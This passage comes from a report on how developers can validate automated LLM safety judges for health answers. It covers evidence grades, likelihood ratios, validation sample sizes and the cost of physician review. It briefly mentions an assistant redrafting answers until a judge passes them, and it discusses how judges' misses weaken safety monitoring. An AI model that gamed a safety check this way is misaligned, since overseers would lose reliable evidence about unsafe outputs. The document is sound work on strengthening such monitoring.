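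Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends a minimum set of records for evaluating any LLM application, including versioned prompts, model names, a human-reviewed sample and, for early systems, at least 100 test examples. For a safety judge, 100 random health answers would be far too few, since only about one would be unsafe. Commey's experiments also show why a validation result should name the prompt version. Adding generic rules to one small model's prompt reduced its score on a test of citations and content from 26 out of 30 to 9. A judge's prompt needs the same caution, although that model was answering questions, not judging.

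### Five grades for a pass

The grades below are a synthesis of these ideas with the evidence on judges' errors. They are not an existing standard.

| Grade | What the developer has shown | Strongest claim allowed | What lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unvalidated** | The judge returned "safe", but nobody has measured its misses. | "The judge passed this answer under this policy." | If nobody can match the log to the answer and the policy, the pass is no evidence at all. |
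| **Validated elsewhere** | People have measured the judge's misses on other kinds of output. | "The judge missed this many unsafe outputs in the named study." | The model, prompt or policy has changed, or people labelled only outputs that the judge had flagged. |
| **Measured** | People have measured misses on unsafe outputs similar to this one. | "For answers of this kind, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least R." | The assistant or its users' questions have changed, the assistant redrafts answers until they pass, or experts dispute the labels. |
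| **Monitored** | In addition, verdicts are stable when people reword the policy, all versions are fixed, and people check a random sample of passes. | "At most this share of the answers passed in this period was unsafe." | The provider updates the judge, the sampling stops, or the sample contains more misses than expected. |
| **Corroborated** | In addition, a different kind of check covers the same harm, and people have measured how often both miss it. | "At most this share of the answers that passed both checks had this harm, and the claim does not depend on the judge alone." | Both checks rely on the same labels, policy or missing facts, or the other check covers only part of the harm. |

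To earn a grade, a pass must also meet the conditions of every grade above it in the table. Good results in one respect therefore cannot make up for a serious weakness in another, which the averaging method allowed. For example, if nobody has measured a judge's misses, its passes remain unvalidated even if rewording the policy changes none of its verdicts.

A bad judge can get a high grade, because the grade shows only how well people know the strength of a pass. The likelihood ratio shows the strength itself. A pass from the coffee brand's automated gate, which caught none of the 23 defects in the brand's own assistant, would count as measured, with a ratio close to 1. A developer should therefore publish the grade, the ratio and the claim together, for example "measured, ratio at least 9.5, for adults' questions about their own health".

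Passes from the same judge can get different grades for different claims. Passes from SARSteer's judge count as measured when the claim is that a model refused or complied, but at most as validated elsewhere when the claim is about a dose of paracetamol. If a model graded the responses behind the safe completion rate in the GPT-6 Astra system card, that rate counts as unvalidated, because no error rates for the graders have been published. OpenAI may well have measured those error rates, and publishing them would raise the grade.

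Nobody has tested whether these grades lead to better decisions, so Graydon and Holloway's criticism of untested methods applies to the grades too. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar results for the same argument, and whether higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. A developer could start by having two reviewers grade the same passes separately. The reviewers would probably disagree most about whether the validation answers were similar enough to the answers in use.

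### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The evidence a developer needs depends on what happens after a pass. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out, standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI. Developers have to decide for themselves, and comparing the downsides of each option is a reasonable way to start.

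Suppose an unsafe health answer causes $5,000 of harm on average, and a physician can review an answer for $2 and catch any danger. Review is worth its cost when the expected harm is more than $2, so the developer should release an answer without review only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 2/5,000, or 0.04%.

The health judge does not meet this standard. Of the 9,415 answers it passes, 10 (0.11%) are unsafe, and the expected harm is $5.31 per passed answer. Physicians should still review every pass, so the judge saves no money.

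To find the likelihood ratio a pass must have, the developer can divide the target odds that an answer is safe by the odds before the pass. A target risk of 0.04% means odds of 2,499 to 1, and the odds before the pass are 99 to 1, so the ratio must be at least 2,499 / 99, or about 25.2. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, safe answers pass 95% of the time, so the miss rate can be at most 0.95 / 25.2, or about 3.8%. By the 3/*n* limit, the developer needs about 80 unsafe validation examples with no misses.

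The developer needs about 125 examples in total if the judge misses one, and about 165 if it misses two. The developer would be wise to plan for misses, because even a judge with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 45% chance of catching all 80.

Finding 80 unsafe answers in random traffic requires labelling about 8,000 answers, which would cost $16,000 at $2 each. If the judge's true miss rate is 1%, the expected harm from a passed answer is about $0.53, so releasing it without review saves about $1.47. The study would pay for itself after about 11,000 passes.

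The requirements rise quickly with the cost of an unsafe answer:

| Average harm from an unsafe answer | Highest risk for release without review | Likelihood ratio needed | Unsafe examples needed, with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 2.5 | 7 |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 25 | 80 |
| $50,000 | 0.004% | 250 | 800 |
| $500,000 | 0.0004% | 2,500 | 8,000 |

These requirements also rise with the base rate. If 10% of the assistant's answers about children's doses were unsafe, a pass on an answer about them would need a ratio of about 280 even at $5,000 per unsafe answer, and the developer would need almost 900 unsafe examples on that topic.

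All these figures assume that the measured ratio applies to the answer in question. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the effect of being wrong about this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here *P* is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. Suppose the judge missed only 1% of unsafe answers in its validation study, so that R₁ is 0.011%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the study no longer applies, perhaps because the assistant has changed, in which case a pass provides no evidence and R₂ is the base rate of 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, above the limit of 0.04%. Even if the judge had a true miss rate of zero under the study's conditions, the developer would need at least 96% confidence that those conditions still held to meet the limit.

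Practitioners distrust figures like that 96%, and the developer cannot measure it directly. But the calculation does show that once the measured miss rate is low, adding validation examples achieves little if the study may be out of date. For an unsafe answer that costs $5,000, a measured pass with a ratio of 25 only just reaches the limit, which leaves no margin for the possibility that the study is out of date. The developer should aim for a monitored pass with a higher ratio, and keep physicians reviewing answers until the evidence is in place.

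At $50,000 per unsafe answer, few developers will find 800 unsafe examples of the right kind, so a corroborated pass becomes more attractive. Adding a second LLM judge would not reduce the number of examples needed, because showing a joint ratio of 250 by counting also takes about 800. A check that engineers can verify without relying only on counting may help more. For example, they can inspect every line of a program that compares doses with an approved table, but they would still have to test how reliably it finds the dose in ordinary prose.

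The cost comparison shows when review stops being worth its price, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At a risk of 0.04%, a million passed answers include 400 unsafe ones, and an average harm of $5,000 per unsafe answer may combine many minor problems with a few deaths. The developer should assess the most severe harms separately and may need to limit them regardless of the price of review. Reviewers' mistakes can also make the comparison misleading. If physicians caught only half of the unsafe answers, review would be worth half as much, and the risk at which it pays for itself would rise from 0.04% to 0.08%, although the answers would be no safer.
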